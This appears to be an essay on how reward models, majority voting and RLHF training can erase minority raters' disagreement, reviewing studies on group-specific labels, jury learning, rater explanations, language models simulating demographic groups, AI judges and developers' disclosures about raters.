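To train a chatbot, the company might ask raters to compare the congratulation with a plainer reply that just answers the woman's question. If the raters who find the congratulation harmful choose the plainer reply and the rest choose the congratulation, 77 percent will choose the congratulation, and the reward model will score it about 1.2 points higher. A single score can't represent the views of both disabled raters and the others. A reward model fitted only to disabled raters would score the congratulation 1.4 points lower than the plainer reply, and one fitted only to the others would score it 1.7 points higher.

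Training can then turn this majority into near unanimity. Developers commonly reward the chatbot for high scores but penalize it for moving too far from how it wrote before. If it used to write both replies equally often, training that fully achieves this aim will make it write the friendly and plain replies in the ratio

e^(lead/β) to 1,

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. With β = 1, the chatbot writes the friendly reply 77 percent of the time, just as often as raters chose it. With β = 0.25, it does so 99 percent of the time.

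### Which disagreements are worth keeping

Fazelpour and Fleisher call this kind of loss "perspectival homogenization", which happens when part of an AI system's design, evaluation or alignment excludes relevant disagreement or weakens its influence. A majority vote excludes the losing side's view, while an average weakens it. They want developers to check for the problem at every step, because the people who collect labels often can't see how their choices affect the model, which a different organization trains. In the example, every team followed normal practice.

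They don't think every minority view deserves to survive. Disagreement is most useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or when people's situations give them different relevant knowledge. If one rater in five says a photo of a bus shows no bus, she has probably made a mistake. But they reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only for subjective questions. Doctors can have good reasons to disagree about how to label medical records. One of five evaluators might notice that a chatbot's answer reveals someone's identity, because she knows of another database that anyone could combine with it, and the other four could wrongly outvote her.

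Disagreement among raters also helps users judge how far to trust the finished system. If raters were split over a certain kind of post, users should be less confident in a filter trained on those labels, but they won't know about the split if the developer publishes only the majority's answers.

Fazelpour and Fleisher accept the achievement thesis, so they warn that recruiting more members of a group may not help if the recruits have never worked through the issue with others. They recommend partnering with community leaders and advocacy groups. Bright and Táíwò's worries apply here, since activists may disagree with most of the group or be much better off than its other members. It is also hard to know in advance which disagreements are relevant. Keeping the individual labels and asking for reasons when they differ would at least let a developer hear those reasons before deciding.

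### Labels by group and by person

The simplest remedy is to store each label with the rater's group. This works only if enough members of the group see each item. With random selection, the company would need about 42 raters per reply to get five disabled ones on average. It would be cheaper to recruit five disabled and five non-disabled raters directly. A majority of the five disabled raters would call the congratulation harmful 94 percent of the time, and a majority of the other five would do so 3 percent of the time. This would make the split easy to see, but the company would still have to decide which reply the chatbot should give. It might also miss a further split, for example between people who have used a wheelchair since childhood and people who started last year.

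Another remedy is to train a model that predicts what each rater would say. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues used such predictions in a method they called jury learning. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six disabled and six non-disabled people, and the system predicts how jurors like that would vote. When practitioners chose the juries, 14 percent of the system's classifications changed. The method requires the developer to decide openly how much weight each group gets, while a majority vote among whichever raters happened to take part does not.

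These predictions are only as good as the labels they are based on, and they can't replace people whom nobody recruited. Detailed records also threaten raters' privacy. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found that four demographic details singled out only 0.1 percent of people in a Pew Research Center survey sample, eight survey answers singled out 18 percent, and the two combined singled out 90 percent. A rater willing to disclose a disability may not want her employer to work out which labels are hers.

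### Asking raters where a judgment came from

A record of someone's race or disability doesn't show whether that part of their identity affected a particular judgment. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, therefore asked 30 crowd workers to explain how their identities affected their judgments. The workers rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary and one for luxury skincare. They then highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with parts of their identity, such as gender or class, and wrote a short explanation.

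One Black woman tagged gender when she objected to the job advertisement and ethnicity when she objected to the skincare one. A fixed demographic label would not have shown which part of her identity mattered in each case. Another woman first called the job advertisement very fair, but on reflection noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people with perfect English. Others wrote that they had trouble judging problems they had never faced. A developer could use these remarks to decide how much weight to give a label.

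But the explanations were uneven. One man's entire comment was "Women". One participant wrote mainly about low incomes but tagged the passage as being about gender, and another didn't state her approval of a sentence because she thought it was obvious. Some found it upsetting to recall painful experiences or felt guilty about their advantages, and one hesitated to share intimate details until she was reassured about her data. Arzberger and colleagues think some participants held back on purpose.

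The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that reflection improved anyone's judgments. Asking people which part of their identity mattered may also have led them to name one when none did. The method was slow, with participants taking an average of 32 minutes to complete the introductory exercises and two texts. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving it for high-stakes or morally complicated cases.

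### Whether the model already knows

A developer might reply that it no longer needs most of these raters, because language models are trained on far more writing by disabled people, Black people and other marginalized groups than five raters could provide. If the company wants to know what a group thinks, it can ask the model. The disabled judges' preference for GPT-4o's comments on ableist language seems to support this.

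*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for this. At least 50 members of a group had judged whether each of 120 online comments was toxic. The researchers then asked AI models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts. It was also more accurate than one woman's guess about what percentage of women would object, so a single rater may be a poor guide to what her group thinks.

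But three to five verdicts are not many. If 80 percent of a group would call a comment toxic, the average of four members' yes-or-no answers is typically off by

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 4) = 0.20,

or 20 percentage points. A model whose estimates are off by that much does as well as asking four people, but asking 50 people would reduce the error to about 6 points. The model that Amin and colleagues tested on narrower groups also did worse as the groups became more specific, and generally did worse for less common racial groups. People were better than most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's reactions would differ. Amin and colleagues warn against assuming that their results extend to moral judgments. The models therefore seem least reliable for the groups that a random panel is most likely to miss.

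Tests on newer models give mixed results. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 correctly estimated the direction of 79 to 83 percent of 382 group differences in opinion surveys, where guessing would get half. Estimates that repeated the national figure counted as half right. This is good evidence that models have some information about how groups differ, though a model can get the direction of a difference right and still be far off about its size.

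In a harder test, Wang, Shan and Ku gave 14 language models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, a person's demographic profile and some of their survey answers, and asked them to predict the person's other answers. The best language models reproduced about 60 percent of the group differences in the Pew survey. A fairly simple statistical model, fitted to other people's answers to the same questions, reproduced 82 percent, so surveying people could recover differences that the language models missed.

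Among the 11 models with public weights, the median model reproduced 76 percent of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22 percent of the differences in their attitudes, such as what they think the government owes people. For example, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Such attitudes are closer to moral judgments than savings are, so a model may reproduce how a group lives much more accurately than what its members think is fair.

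Wang, Shan and Ku also gave the models one person's answers paired with a randomly chosen person's profile. Differences in the models' output mostly followed the profile, which suggests that the models were responding to the label and making little use of the answers.

### Imitations of a group

A model trained on a group's writing may still not learn the group's views, because online text rarely shows who wrote it. A passage that mentions "a blind person" may well be by someone who can see. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) used 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models from 2023 to compare models' answers with those of people who had an identity and people imitating it. When the models spoke as non-binary people or people with impaired vision about their lives and political opinions,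 their answers were often closer to the imitations. GPT-4, speaking as someone with impaired vision, connected its views on immigration to being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. They tended to describe non-binary people as having their pronouns ignored, while non-binary participants also mentioned using more than one set of pronouns. However, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found no tendency for the models to answer like outsiders when judging whether messages were toxic, so the problem may be smaller for simple labels than for explanations. They also note that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet, so training data can't include posts by those people.

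*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) seems to find the opposite problem. In an American survey, people's political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' answers they explained 60 to 69 percent. A model can overstate how much of the variation group membership explains and still make the groups look too similar. Suppose two equally large groups average 2.8 and 3.2 on a five-point question, and their members typically differ from their group's average by a full point. Group membership then explains about 4 percent of the variation. If a model's answers average 2.9 and 3.1 and typically differ from those averages by only a tenth of a point, the gap between the groups is halved, but group membership explains 50 percent of the variation.

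Few of these tests concern moral judgments directly. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) used dilemmas about whose life to save and found that when older models imitated groups whose choices differed substantially, the imitations were often very similar. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that models' answers changed little when they were told to answer as people of different ages or genders. But it had no human results by group, so we can't say how much the answers should have changed.

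### When an AI model is the judge

Developers increasingly use AI models to label text and grade other models, usually without telling them whose judgment to give. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with people who had rated how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. When the instructions mentioned no group, instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests, gave ratings closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters, and closer to those of college-educated raters than to those of less educated ones. So even if a model has absorbed a minority's judgments, it may not use them unless the instructions ask for them.

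Asking a model to answer as a member of a group can move its ratings further from that group's. When Occhipinti and colleagues told the tuned models to judge offensiveness as a Black person would, the models' ratings moved about 0.3 points further from those of actual Black raters on a five-point scale. Black raters had found the texts slightly more offensive than average, and the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling a model to answer as a woman still raised its ratings. Versions of the models without this tuning moved closer to every group, but much of that improvement came from correcting a general error, because they had been rating offensiveness too harshly for everyone. The largest model in this experiment had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

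Researchers can also easily mistake the loss of disagreement for success. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three older models rate the safety of prompts, each accompanied by a description of a person. They counted it as a strength that the ratings depended little on the description. Such consistency suits a company that wants one safety standard for all its users, but if disabled and non-disabled people disagree about a reply, a model that gives the same rating for both fails to reflect their disagreement.

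A company that uses AI models this way still needs human raters to check whether the models are right. Amin and colleagues could measure their models' errors only because at least 50 members of each group had judged every comment.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI published unusually detailed information about the people who rated replies for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well their answers agreed with its researchers', and had most comparisons labeled by one contractor each. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about half were Southeast Asian and about a tenth were Black. The researchers suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, raters from that group should perhaps count for more. A year later, OpenAI disclosed nothing in its GPT-4 technical report about how it constructed its datasets.

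Rastogi and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the backgrounds of DIVE's diverse raters, though not of its policy raters. But DIVE is a research dataset, and its raters may differ from the people who judge replies for Google's products. None of these documents shows who supplies moral judgments for the models that OpenAI and Google sell today.

Developers could report, without identifying any raters, how many people judged each item, how many of them belonged to the group it concerned, what rule the company used to dismiss raters, and how often groups of raters disagreed. A company that relies on AI judges could name the groups whose members had checked the judges' verdicts and report the error rate for each group.
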